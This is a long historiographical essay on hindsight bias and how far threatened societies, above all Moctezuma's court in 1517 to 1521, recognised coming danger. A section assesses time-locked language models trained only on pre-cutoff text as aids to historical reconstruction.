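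Malo urged Kīna‘u to gather the chiefs and seek wider knowledge of the changing world, but it is unclear whether he convinced anyone. Eleven weeks later, Kīna‘u (1837) wrote to Captain Shaw of the *Europa* to ask who his passengers were, because the kingdom did not admit French subjects connected with the Roman Catholic Church. She was clearly screening foreigners, but her question is weak evidence that she shared Malo's fear, because the religious ban explains it well enough without his letter.

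The speech of Miantonomi, the sachem (chief) of the Narragansetts in New England, reads as an even clearer warning. In about 1642 he visited the Montauketts of Long Island and told them that Indians must unite as the English had, "otherwise we shall be all gone shortly". He said their fathers had had plenty of deer, turkeys and fish, but the English had taken the land and cut down the trees, and their hogs were spoiling the clam banks. He proposed a coordinated attack forty days later, with three fires as the signal. If he said all this, he had passed through all four stages of recognition.

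The account comes from Lion Gardiner, an English military engineer who had settled near the Montauketts. He wrote his narrative, excerpted as *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*, in 1660, and it was first printed in 1833. Neither Gardiner nor his informant, the Montaukett sachem Wyandanch, heard the speech. Wyandanch was away from home when Miantonomi spoke to the tribe's elders, and they told him nothing for three days. Gardiner then suggested a way to find out, which he does not describe, and Wyandanch learned the story from the elders and reported it to him. The speech was translated into English along the way, and the surviving text dates from about eighteen years after it was given.

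The last two men both had something to gain. Wyandanch was a rival of the Narragansetts and had sold Gardiner his island. In 1660 Gardiner was trying to persuade the colonial governors that the Narragansetts were still plotting, and complaining that he had warned them "all in vain". A speech that called for killing English men, women and children suited his purpose. In a covering letter, Gardiner insisted that he had written only the truth, but he invited his readers to take out or put in what they pleased and mentioned that he had inserted some later events.

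Some evidence supports the account. During an earlier Narragansett visit, Gardiner had told Wyandanch that he would write everything down in his book, and he sent news of the speech to two colonial leaders soon after it happened, so he may have worked from his own notes. He also had little reason to invent the complaint about hogs and clam banks, because he needed a plot, not an understandable grievance for the plotters.

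Gardiner wrote after the plot had failed and Miantonomi had died, but fifteen years before the war that broke the Narragansetts' power. He is therefore a retrospective source for the plot but a contemporary one for the Narragansetts' displacement. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that Miantonomi expressed the idea in 1642 that English settlement would leave the Indians "all gone". But even if Gardiner made up every word, somebody in New England had expressed it by 1660.

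Both verdicts depend on when the accounts were written. If Malo's words had first appeared in a memoir of the 1890s, they would be better evidence about grief after the overthrow than about the chiefs of 1837. If Gardiner's original message to the colonial leaders were found, we could rule out eighteen years of embellishment, but Wyandanch's rivalry with the Narragansetts would still be a possible source of bias.

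### Documents that editors left out

Historians depend on editors, who choose which documents to print after the outcome is known. A study of US State Department cables found that what editors print can differ from what officials marked as important at the time.

The Qianlong emperor of China prepared for a possible British attack in 1793, but he became a textbook example of a ruler who missed a threat because he told George III that year that he had no use for British manufactures. *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III* (Harrison, 2017) traces this reputation largely to an editorial choice. Lord Macartney's embassy had asked for trading ports, lower taxes, an island near Ningbo and territory near Guangzhou. The emperor refused, and within days he warned his coastal governors that England was "stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean". He ordered them to strengthen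 their defences, keep the British off the islands, and avoid raising duties on British goods even slightly, so that the British would have no excuse to attack. When archivists in Beijing published 47 documents on the embassy in the 1920s, they ended with the letter to George III and left out the military response, although the letter to the governors was in the same archive. They had lived through the revolution of 1911, and the selection suited their view of the fallen dynasty as ignorant and obsessed with ritual. Much of the emperor's secret correspondence about defence was in other archives that they had not opened. The American historian John K. Fairbank, who wanted to show the Chinese side, relied on documents selected this way and passed the same view of the dynasty on to English readers. A collection of more than 600 documents, published in 1996, shows a court mainly concerned with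 a possible British attack.

Historians can guard against hindsight bias to some extent by writing down what they expect missing documents to contain. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls such a prediction a retrodiction. Historians make them all the time without admitting it. One historian concluded that Churchill and Roosevelt's friendship had effectively settled Britain's First World War debts to the United States by 1940, but British and American archives later showed that the two governments kept quarrelling over them for decades.

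A retrodiction has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and it should include a level of confidence. Gill and colleagues suggest that historians add such predictions to the end of an article, or publish them in a report before going to the archive. Historians can also check the implicit predictions in older books against documents released since. The most ambitious proposal is a tournament in which organizers who have already seen some newly released papers ask historians to predict what the papers contain and to record their reasons and confidence. With enough predictions, the organizers could check whether historians who say they are 80 percent sure are right about 80 percent of the time.

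The embassy papers would have been a good test of the view that the emperor ignored the British threat. In 1990, a historian who held that view could have guessed how many of the unpublished documents concerned coastal defence. A guess of "hardly any" would have been far too low.

There are reasons to expect many such failures. Gill and colleagues cite studies in which social scientists forecasting trends during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic did no better than ordinary Americans. Nobody yet knows whether historians are better at predicting the past. The method also depends on new evidence eventually appearing, so it works well for a government that releases its files after twenty years but poorly for a people whose conquerors burned their books.

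### Models that have not read the ending

In the past few years, researchers have built a new aid for reconstructing what people knew, called a time-locked language model. A language model is a program that learns from a huge collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. A time-locked model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so in principle its answers cannot depend on anything that happened later.

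A modern model told to answer as if it were 1913 may still write like a modern one, although this approach would be much cheaper. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They gave the model passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second program, trained to date prose, then estimated the date of each continuation. Its estimates for GPT-4o were most often in the twenty-first century, while those for the real passages, and for a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, were most often in the early twentieth. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

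Training a modern model further on period prose worked better. The dating program could hardly tell the results from real text, but people still could. When expert readers had to pick the real passage out of four, they chose it 56 percent of the time and the retrained model's answer 30 percent of the time. Chance would have given 25 percent each.

These experiments mostly concern style, and newer models may be better mimics. Removing their knowledge of the outcome is harder. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, argue that no instruction can fully remove it, because a model trained on modern text has knowledge of later events built into it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which modern models reproduced past economic figures from memory even when instructed to respect a historical boundary. In the experiments by Underwood and colleagues, up to 20 percent of some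 models' answers contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. Fischhoff's students had similar difficulty when asked to ignore an ending they had read.

The alternative is to start from scratch. The table compares three projects that did this. A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Training text | How its makers taught it to answer questions |
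|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | With text from before the cutoff |
| Talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | With old manuals and reference books, then feedback from modern models |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, almost 98 percent from Harvard Library books | With answers built from words in old documents |

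Economic historians and their colleagues in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a series of language models with five different cutoff dates for their training text, which are listed in daily.dev's summary of the project. A researcher could ask the 1929 and 1933 models the same question and compare the answers.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released the model described in *Introducing talkie* in April 2026. They trained it on text up to the end of 1930 because the American public domain extends no further. After this training, the model could only continue a text, so they used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach it to converse. They also had Anthropic's model Claude grade its replies and hold practice conversations with it. This process reintroduced some modern habits, and an earlier version answered in lists as a result.

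Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid that problem when they built TypewriterLM, which they released in June. Every answer they trained it on could contain only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Modern models helped choose examples and write the first 1,000 questions, but their own historical model wrote most of the rest.

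### What "surprise" measures

Levine and colleagues wanted to know how well Talkie's training text anticipated the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising each was to the model. Surprise here is a measure of probability and has nothing to do with feeling. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying these together gives a probability *P* for a whole description. Its surprise is

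−log₂ *P* ÷ (length in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one letter. Suppose two descriptions are each 100 bytes long, and one has a surprise of 1.0 and the other 1.2. The model gives the second a probability 2²⁰ times smaller, or about a million times.

Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and found that surprise rose around the cutoffs of several historical models. Surprise stayed flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model trained on text about the whole period, and fell slightly for recent events. The test therefore detects whether a model was trained on text about a period.

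A model's surprise is a much poorer measure of whether people could have seen an event coming. A sentence about television can be surprising because the word is rare in old books, even if the event itself was easy to predict. In the test by Luo and colleagues, surprise began to rise for events shortly before the models' cutoffs, which their training data could have covered. Newspaper editors also chose the events in hindsight, for their importance, so the list leaves out wars and collapses that people expected but that never happened. A fairer test would pair each event with an alternative that did not happen, described in equally old-fashioned words, and check to which of the two the model assigns the higher probability.

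A model's answers to direct questions are no easier to interpret. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked the model, Talkie, whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But the answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible trouble between China and Japan. A reader who knows about 1939 could quote it as proof of either complacency or foresight.

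### Leaks and missing voices

Later text gets into these models despite the filters. Talkie's training text ends in 1930, but it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and produced details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This makes its answer about a second world war less useful as evidence. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues. For a journal or series, the catalogue may give the year of the first volume, so volumes published much later passed as pre-1913 text. This is the same mistake as filing Gardiner's account under 1642. Ranke-4B's developers guard against it by dropping texts of doubtful date and assuming the latest possible date for the rest, according to one of them in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

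These researchers found few leaks of later information. When Luo and colleagues asked the models about events after their cutoffs, at most 0.9 percent of the answers showed real knowledge of the event, even by a lenient standard. The models failed far more often on events before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM could explain and correctly date only 6.2 percent of those events, and Talkie 34.5 percent. Even if a historical model can't describe a danger, people at the time may have known about it.

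A cutoff also fixes only the latest date of the training text. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply gave James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. A historian looking for the state of opinion in 1930 may therefore get an average of several generations. Breen recommends using such models as a way into the sources, never as a replacement for them.

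The models' most serious limit for studying displaced societies is that they are trained on surviving print. When Breen asked Talkie about its profession, age and home, the answers described mostly men, often in London, with occupations such as physician and journalist. TypewriterLM's training text is mainly American and British. Göttlich and colleagues cite another researcher's warning that historical models can reproduce colonial hierarchies, because their training text depends on which archives survived, which languages dominate and what libraries have digitized. A model trained on English books of the 1890s might help show what American readers thought about Hawai‘i, but its training text would include very little of what Hawaiians wrote to one another.

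Some groups are extending the method to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Poles had no independent state for most of the nineteenth century, but they had printing presses, so a model can be trained on their own accounts. Earlier texts are scarce even in English, and the model in wal.sh's *presci-6L256d*, which stops at 1543, was trained on only 306. No comparable collection of Nahuatl writing survives from before 1519, so a time-locked model cannot reconstruct what Moctezuma's advisers believed.

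## Worked case: what Moctezuma's court knew, 1517 to 1521

Nobody who sat in Moctezuma's council left an account of its discussions. His closest advisers died in the war, and the Spaniards burned so many books that none of the sixteen surviving painted manuscripts from before the conquest comes from Tenochtitlan. Historians rely mainly on six sources by outsiders and later writers. The table lists them roughly in the order they were written, and most of its details come from *Burying the White Gods*. The last source is the friar Diego Durán's *Historia de las Indias de la Nueva España*.

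| Source | Date of writing | Writer | What the writer could know of the court's debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés's letters to Charles V | 1519 to 1522 for the war years | The Spanish commander | What Moctezuma and his officials told him through two interpreters |
| Annals of Tlatelolco | Probably the mid-1540s | Unnamed Nahuas of Tlatelolco, next to Tenochtitlan | Nothing directly |
| López de Gómara's history | Published in 1552 | Cortés's chaplain and secretary, who never went to the New World | Only what Cortés and other Spaniards told him |
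| Florentine Codex, Book Twelve | Interviews in the 1550s, manuscript of 1577 | Nahua scholars working under the friar Bernardino de Sahagún | Very little, since their informants had been young men in 1519 |
| Bernal Díaz's memoir | 1560s | A soldier who served under Cortés | What he heard at audiences with Moctezuma |
| Durán's history | About 1581 | A Spanish friar who grew up among Nahuatl speakers | Nothing directly, though he used Nahua informants and paintings |

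Cortés's letters are the only source that a known eyewitness certainly wrote during these events. He never wrote that anyone took him for a god. The second letter, dated October 1520, when the Spaniards had lost Tenochtitlan and not yet retaken it, is also a legal defence. Cortés had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission, and Charles V could annex only lands that submitted freely or that he won in a just war. Cortés therefore needed to show that Moctezuma had sworn loyalty before the Mexica rebelled.

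The other sources are less independent than they look. Díaz followed López de Gómara's book almost section by section, copying it in some places and arguing with it in others. Durán knew a great deal about Nahua life but filled gaps with guesses. Townsend gives an example in *The 1522 Collective*, her introduction to a 2025 book of essays. Durán has Moctezuma calmly choose the next king of Texcoco from five sons, but the real succession led to a civil war.

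Sahagún's Nahua co-authors included Antonio Valeriano and Martín Jacobita, whose names appear in the 2023 online edition of the codex, *Historia general de las cosas de Nueva España (Florentine Codex)*. James Lockhart, who translated their account of the conquest, noticed that it resembles a fable, with comets and a terrified king, until the Spanish massacre of dancers at a festival in 1520, and reads like a military record from the uprising that followed. The elders whom the authors interviewed had probably fought in those battles, but they had not been in the palace in 1519.

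### How the omens and the returning god entered the story

*Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 01*, translated by Lockhart, lists eight omens. A flame stood in the night sky for a year. One temple burned down, lightning struck another without thunder, and a comet fell in daylight. The lake boiled up without wind and flooded houses. A woman cried at night that her children were about to go forever. Hunters brought Moctezuma a grey bird with a mirror in its head, in which he saw armed men riding deer. People with two heads appeared and then vanished.

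The flame is dated both to ten years before the Spaniards arrived and to the year Twelve House (1517), only two years before Cortés. Fires, lightning and floods must have been common enough that anyone looking for signs after the conquest had plenty to choose from. The bird is harder to explain as coincidence because nobody in Mexico had seen cavalry, so someone probably invented or reshaped that omen later.

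The historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto found that the omens almost exactly match passages in Greek and Latin books that Sahagún's students could read. Other Nahuatl accounts don't include the omens. The Tlaxcalan writer Diego Muñoz Camargo repeated them in 1580, but his omens still concern the Aztec capital, and Lockhart concluded that he copied them from Sahagún's project.

Townsend suggests that educated Nahuas would have wanted such signs because a story in which the priests had read them correctly defended their own families. These Nahuas were sons and grandsons of the old elite, including the priests whose work had been to foresee disasters. If those priests had known nothing of the Spaniards, people could blame their families. Durán recorded similar accusations in his history, where Moctezuma calls his seers liars, and some of them weep in cages and beg for a quick death. The king of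 Texcoco then tells Moctezuma that his astrologers have been very careless, because the sign he thinks is new has been in the sky for a long time.

This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Many of Sahagún's assistants came from Tlatelolco, which Tenochtitlan had conquered, and the historian Kevin Terraciano has suggested that they may have enjoyed describing the Tenochtitlan court collapsing in panic. In some other versions, the seers tell the truth and Moctezuma is too proud to listen. All these stories make sense as attempts to assign blame after the defeat, so none is good evidence of what anyone believed in 1519.

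The charge of late recognition appears in this literature itself. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 13*, Moctezuma sends sorcerers against the approaching Spaniards. On the road they meet a drunk man, who turns out to be the god Tezcatlipoca. In Sahagún's Spanish version, the god asks whether it has only now occurred to Moctezuma to wake up, and tells the sorcerers that there is no remedy. They look back and see Tenochtitlan burning, as the writers knew it later had.

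The Quetzalcoatl story grew in a similar way. Susan Gillespie studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl. In the older evidence he is a feathered serpent associated with the boundary between earth and sky, and no known pre-conquest myth has him leave and promise to return. In Spanish texts of the 1530s, a mortal king leads his followers away after a struggle for power. Spanish writers of the 1540s call this king Quetzalcoatl, and the friar Motolinía adds that the Mexicans took Cortés's white sails for the god's temples arriving by sea. The complete story first appears in Sahagún's codex, in the 1560s.

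Early drafts show how Sahagún changed the account of Quetzalcoatl. In the version his assistants wrote in the 1550s, Quetzalcoatl was a god. In marginal notes, Sahagún called him a great wizard and "another Hercules". As Townsend explains, the assistants then translated the notes into Nahuatl and added them to the text, leaving out Hercules.

Not every specialist rejects the legend. In *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a review of a book by the historian Matthew Restall, Grunberg (2022) argues that Indigenous sources confirm that Moctezuma alluded to Quetzalcoatl's return in his welcome speech. He also thinks that belief that the Spaniards were divine weakened resistance for months, until the Mexica saw them up close in the capital. As evidence, he notes that Cuauhtémoc, the last Mexica ruler, sent the dried heads of Spaniards and horses around the empire to prove that they could die.

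The heads suggest that some people in the provinces had doubts, but they reveal little about Moctezuma's council. The Indigenous accounts are weaker support because they all date from the 1540s or later, after friars had spent years teaching the sons of nobles.

The Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a dangerous spirit or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. Díaz writes that Cortés, as a joke, once sent an old musketeer named Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, to frighten some local enemies as a *teotl*. The joke makes sense only if the word could suggest a sorcerer.

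### What the court learned before the Spaniards reached the capital

The court noticed the newcomers early. According to Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 02*, five officials went out by canoe to the first ship, posing as traders to spy on it. They brought back glass beads and a message that the strangers would soon come to Mexico. Moctezuma told them to keep the matter secret. According to *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 03*, he ordered lookouts at named places along the coast and informed a few of his highest lords.

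Sahagún's Spanish text identifies the visitor as Juan de Grijalva, who came in 1518. But the next ships appear a year later, at the end of the year Thirteen Rabbit (roughly 1518), which would put the first ship in 1517. The writers probably merged two expeditions.

A story about a vigilant court would have flattered the writers' families as much as one about a court that could read omens, so the account of the coastal watch needs independent support. Díaz provides some. In the extracts in Oregon State University's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico*, Moctezuma tells Cortés that he heard of one captain at Champotón about two years earlier and of another, with four ships, a year after that. Díaz also names two envoys who met Cortés on the coast, Teuthlille and Cuitalpitoc, who are clearly the Tentlil and Cuitlalpitoc who visit the first ship in the codex. The names in the codex cannot have come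 from Díaz, who wrote later and whose manuscript stayed in Guatemala, according to an introduction to Diaz Del Castillo's *The Discovery And Conquest Of Mexico*. The two men were therefore probably real, though the names don't prove that they saw a ship in 1517.

The court took longer to identify the danger. After Cortés landed on April 21, 1519, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, ships and "deer", as the Mexica called horses. Several conquistadors and the Nahua sources describe the painters. Mexica officials routinely used painted records to keep accounts of distant provinces, though some Spaniards found the pictures quaint. Díaz adds that Moctezuma had seen pictures of the Spaniards' battles on the coast and in Tlaxcala.

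According to the codex, the messengers also told him that a cannon shot had turned a tree to dust, that the strangers dressed in iron and carried iron weapons, and that their huge dogs had burning eyes. Townsend takes the codex's constant references to iron as evidence that the Mexica understood the technological gap from the start. But these references are doubtful evidence of what the Mexica understood in 1519, because the codex's informants knew how the war had ended and had lived with iron for more than thirty years. Their emphasis on iron shows what they thought had decided the war, but their rulers may not have seen it that way when the war began.

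The evidence that Moctezuma received constant reports is better. The codex describes messengers arriving as others left, and in Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 06*, envoys from the coast refuse a day's rest because they have to reach him. These scenes come from the less reliable half of Book Twelve, but Cortés, who had no reason to flatter the Mexica, also reported Moctezuma's messengers in every town he passed through. By the autumn of 1519 the court must have known that the Spaniards won battles and that the Tlaxcalans had joined them.

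It is unclear whether Moctezuma believed the danger was serious. The codex describes him as unable to eat or sleep, but its writers could hardly have known that. It also describes crowds weeping and debating the news in the streets, in a passage that Fitch (2004) includes in *Moctezuma Learns of Malinche*. The elders could have remembered such scenes, and if they did, the news was no longer secret. But the public's fear is little evidence of what Moctezuma himself believed.

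His actions are better evidence. He offered the Spaniards yearly tribute if they would turn back. In both Durán and the codex, he sends sorcerers against them, which would have made little sense if he thought they were gods. Townsend also believes he tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed on the way.

Those attacks are less certain than she suggests. Cortés accused Moctezuma of plotting an ambush at Cholula, but he did so to justify his own massacre there. In the Florentine Codex, the Cholulans are unarmed victims. If Cortés invented the plot, historians lose one of the strongest signs that Moctezuma took the danger seriously.

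### Letting the Spaniards in

Moctezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan on November 8, 1519, without ordering his army to stop them. Two Spanish accounts support Townsend's view that he could not risk a long battle so close to home. López de Gómara wrote that Moctezuma feared an immediate uprising among the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and others, and thought it dishonourable to attack a handful of men who called themselves ambassadors. Díaz wrote that Moctezuma's captains and priests warned him the Spaniards would fight him in his subject towns.

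These passages are closer to one Spanish guess about the king's reasoning than to two witness accounts, because neither writer attended the council and Díaz had López de Gómara's book at hand when he wrote. The guess is reasonable, since many of the king's subjects did later change sides. Other historians have suggested that the king was waiting for the dry season, acting from caution or trying to keep his plans secret.

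His speech of welcome doesn't establish what he thought of Cortés. In Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*, Moctezuma tells Cortés that he and earlier rulers have only been looking after the throne for him. Cortés reported a similar speech, without any mention of Quetzalcoatl, and presented it as a surrender. Townsend thinks Moctezuma may have said something like it, because it follows the conventions of courtly Nahuatl, in which a host could offer a guest everything without meaning to give anything away. Cortés also heard the speech through two interpreters, one translating Nahuatl into Maya and the other Maya into Spanish.

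Townsend and the historian Francis Brooks argue that Moctezuma went on ruling for about five months after Cortés arrived. Cortés claimed to have arrested him within a week, but in his own letter he describes Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in control at the next. The arrest more likely came in April 1520, when Captain Pánfilo de Narváez landed with a larger Spanish army to seize Cortés. According to almost every account except Cortés's, Moctezuma's messengers brought the Spaniards this news, so his intelligence service was still working better than theirs.

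When the city rose against the Spaniards, Moctezuma urged his people from a rooftop to stop fighting because "we are not their match". Townsend suggests that he may have meant it, and adds that if so he was right. But he was in chains, and a prisoner would probably have said the same thing whether he believed it or not, so the speech is weak evidence either way of what he believed.

### What the court could not learn

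Above all, the court could not learn how many ships Spain could send. Durán has one adviser predict that the first explorers were only scouting a route and that others would follow, but this is weak evidence because Durán wrote sixty years later, when the prediction had already come true. Díaz's version is slightly stronger evidence. Moctezuma asks whether the people on the earlier ships belonged to the same nation, and Cortés answers that they did and had come to explore the harbours for him. Cortés adds that the emperor will soon send pious men to teach them.

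If Díaz remembered correctly, Moctezuma knew by November 1519 that more Spaniards would come. He had no way to find out whether that meant one ship or a hundred. No Mexica had seen Seville or Cuba, and Moctezuma could not send spies across the Atlantic. The Spaniards had printed books about the New World, and in July 1520 the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures on display in Brussels.

The court got better evidence in the spring of 1520, when Narváez arrived with the fourth expedition in four years, a larger one than Cortés's. A careful observer could have concluded that more were likely. But Narváez's arrival also made the Spaniards look divided, and the Mexica planned to exploit this. Few would have guessed that most of his men would join Cortés within weeks.

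Seven more ships reached the coast in 1520, and three in early 1521. Estimates of the total number of Spaniards who came range from about 2,100, the figure Grunberg prefers, to Restall's 3,000. By either estimate, the few hundred men Moctezuma's painters and spies could count in 1519 were a small part of the force that eventually came.

The court also could not know that smallpox would arrive in 1520, or that its enemies' alliance with Cortés would survive his expulsion from the city. It had no frame of reference for Spain's claims either. Cortés was collecting statements for a lawsuit in a distant kingdom, and Moctezuma could not have known that polite words about Charles V might later make his people rebels under Spanish law.

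### A different reading of the same decision

Restall, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), agrees with Townsend that Moctezuma was neither a coward nor a believer in white gods. But he thinks Moctezuma brought the Spaniards into the city because he wanted them there. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books says Restall suggests that Moctezuma, who kept a zoo and botanical gardens, wanted to add the foreigners to his collection, an idea the reviewer finds far-fetched. Kirkus Reviews describes a more political motive in the same book: Moctezuma hoped to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule.

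In Restall's account, Moctezuma did misjudge the danger. Restall told Rotondi (2022), in *4 Myths About When Montezuma Met Cortés*, that Moctezuma's spies surrounded the Spaniards, but that his confidence in his own authority left him "not able to see how extensive the Spanish threat was". Restall thinks Moctezuma believed he had already won, whereas Townsend thinks he understood that he could not win. Either belief would have led him to let Cortés in.

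The reported attacks on the road could help decide between them. Restall holds that Moctezuma never attacked the Spaniards directly during their march, although he had many chances. If Townsend is right that Moctezuma tried to kill them, he probably didn't want them as guests. But the evidence for the attacks comes largely from Spaniards who needed to show that he was treacherous.

Restall's best evidence is that no letter or report survives from the 235 days the Spaniards spent in Tenochtitlan before open war, although Cortés was a trained notary who claimed to control an empire. This fits the view that the Spaniards were guests under guard. But Cortés wrote in October 1520 that he had lost his papers in the flight from the city, so the missing records are weaker evidence than they seem.

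Grunberg criticizes Restall for treating early and late sources, and eyewitnesses and hearsay, as equally good, and lists many factual errors. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Restall ignores several soldiers who were present and testified that Moctezuma had accepted some form of vassalage, including witnesses at an inquiry meant to damage Cortés. Their testimony makes it harder to argue that Cortés made the scene up, but it doesn't show that Moctezuma understood what he was accepting. Even Grunberg thinks a real submission is very unlikely.

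### Was defeat inevitable?

Townsend's defence of Moctezuma depends partly on her view that Cortés, "or some other soon-to-follow expedition", was bound to conquer the Aztecs. She knows who won, so this judgment needs the same scrutiny as the claim that Moctezuma should have seen the danger. Whether Cortés himself was bound to win is a separate question from whether some European would eventually have won.

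Cortés's victory was far from certain. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died in the flight from Tenochtitlan on June 30, 1520. During the final siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of the Spaniards' allies went home. Restall estimates that the attackers outnumbered the Mexica army by about five to one, and that only one attacker in 200 was Spanish. The attacking force could have fallen apart if Tlaxcala had abandoned the alliance. If a historian thinks that in late 1519 Cortés had a 75 percent chance of success, the average discount for hindsight lowers that estimate to about 60 percent.

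The case for an eventual European victory is stronger. Spanish ships would have kept coming after a defeat, especially once people in Europe had seen the gold. Ships also helped hold the alliance together. After the disaster of the forty captives, Cortés reported that messengers had brought powder and crossbows from a new ship, and that the surrounding peoples then returned to his side. In other accounts, they returned because a Mexica prophecy of victory within eight days had failed.

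The Mexica adapted quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. But when they captured a cannon, they had no powder or shot for it, so they sank it in the lake. Hugh Thomas has suggested that with better luck they might have modernized as Japan did under the Meiji emperor, an idea Townsend finds unbelievable. She also disbelieves Fernández-Armesto's view that, without a few spectacularly successful conquistadors, Indigenous peoples might have killed off the colonizers who approached them.

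She supports her view with similar European victories elsewhere, but her examples include Hernando de Soto, who won battles in what is now the southeastern United States, died there in 1542 and left no colony. She also treats disease too quickly, arguing that smallpox cannot have decided the war because it struck Cortés's allies as well as the Mexica. But most of the Spaniards had some immunity, so an epidemic that weakened both Indigenous armies made the Spaniards relatively stronger. It also killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his accession.

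Conquest was therefore likely in the long run, but a Mexica victory in 1520 might have postponed it by a year or by a generation, and the delay would have mattered enormously to the people alive then. Hindsight makes it easy to treat those outcomes as the same because they all end in conquest.

### Atahuallpa at Cajamarca

Diamond accepted the story of the returning god, and so called Moctezuma's miscalculation grosser than Atahuallpa's. Without that story, Atahuallpa's probably looks worse. Moctezuma had heard of foreign ships at least a year before Cortés landed, and he followed the Spaniards' march through many messengers. Atahuallpa relied mainly on one envoy's mistaken report. Unlike Cortés, Pizarro also had the precedent of Mexico, which, as Townsend notes, had given Spaniards good reason to believe that they could seize a king and survive.

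The sources for Atahuallpa's thinking are no better than those for Moctezuma's. Diamond built his narrative of the capture from accounts by six of Pizarro's companions, including Hernando and Pedro Pizarro. They witnessed the ambush but not Atahuallpa's conversations with his envoy, and they wrote as victors whose side had executed him in 1533. Portraying him as overconfident made their success look bolder. The Incas had no writing system in which to record their own version.

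Atahuallpa's actions still partly support Diamond's judgment. With his large army nearby, he had little reason to enter the square where Pizarro's men were hiding unless he thought the Spaniards were harmless or believed he was trapping them. The ransom is weaker evidence, because a prisoner might pay even if he expected his captors to stay. Atahuallpa probably failed to identify the danger in time, though he had much less chance to do so than Moctezuma.

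### Verdicts on the Mexica court

The percentages below are rough judgments. They are lowest where the evidence consists of a single action that fits both Townsend's Moctezuma and Restall's.

| Stage | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the newcomers | The court knew of foreign ships by 1518, and perhaps by 1517. | 95% |
| Identifying the danger: war | By the time the Spaniards approached the capital, the court knew that they won battles and had gained powerful allies. | 90% |
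| Identifying the danger: reinforcements | Before 1520 the court did not realize how many more Spaniards could come. | 80% |
| Believing it serious | Before November 1519 Moctezuma thought the Spaniards could threaten his rule, and did not see them merely as useful or curious guests. | 65% |
| Deciding to respond | Moctezuma let the Spaniards in as a deliberate policy and was not paralysed by religious fear. | 85% |
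| Reason for the decision | He let them in mainly because he thought a battle near the capital would cost him his empire. | 50% |

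## Counting false alarms and societies that survived

Moctezuma must have received reports of rebellious towns, enemy plots and bad omens every year. Most probably came to nothing, but no list survives, so nobody can count the false alarms. Their effect is easier to study in twentieth-century cases, because modern governments kept records of both false and accurate warnings.

### Signals and noise

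When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American codebreakers had been reading its diplomatic messages for more than a year. Some writers found it hard to believe that such a well-informed government could be surprised, so they suspected a plot in Washington. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, offered another explanation in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She called evidence that pointed to the attack a signal, and evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere noise. Officials had plenty of signals, but, as RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her theory, they did not see them amid the noise.

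In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each. Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships at Manila, at the Panama Canal and along the American west coast. An officer who took every such request as a sign of attack would have expected attacks in half a dozen places. The Honolulu request was unusually detailed, so it deserved more attention than the rest, but it was much weaker evidence of a planned bombing raid than it now seems to readers who know about the December attack.

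Wohlstetter's labels, "signal" and "noise", depend on the outcome, so nobody could have sorted the messages that way before the attack. If Japan had attacked the Panama Canal instead of Pearl Harbor, historians would count the Honolulu message as noise and some forgotten report from Panama as the signal.

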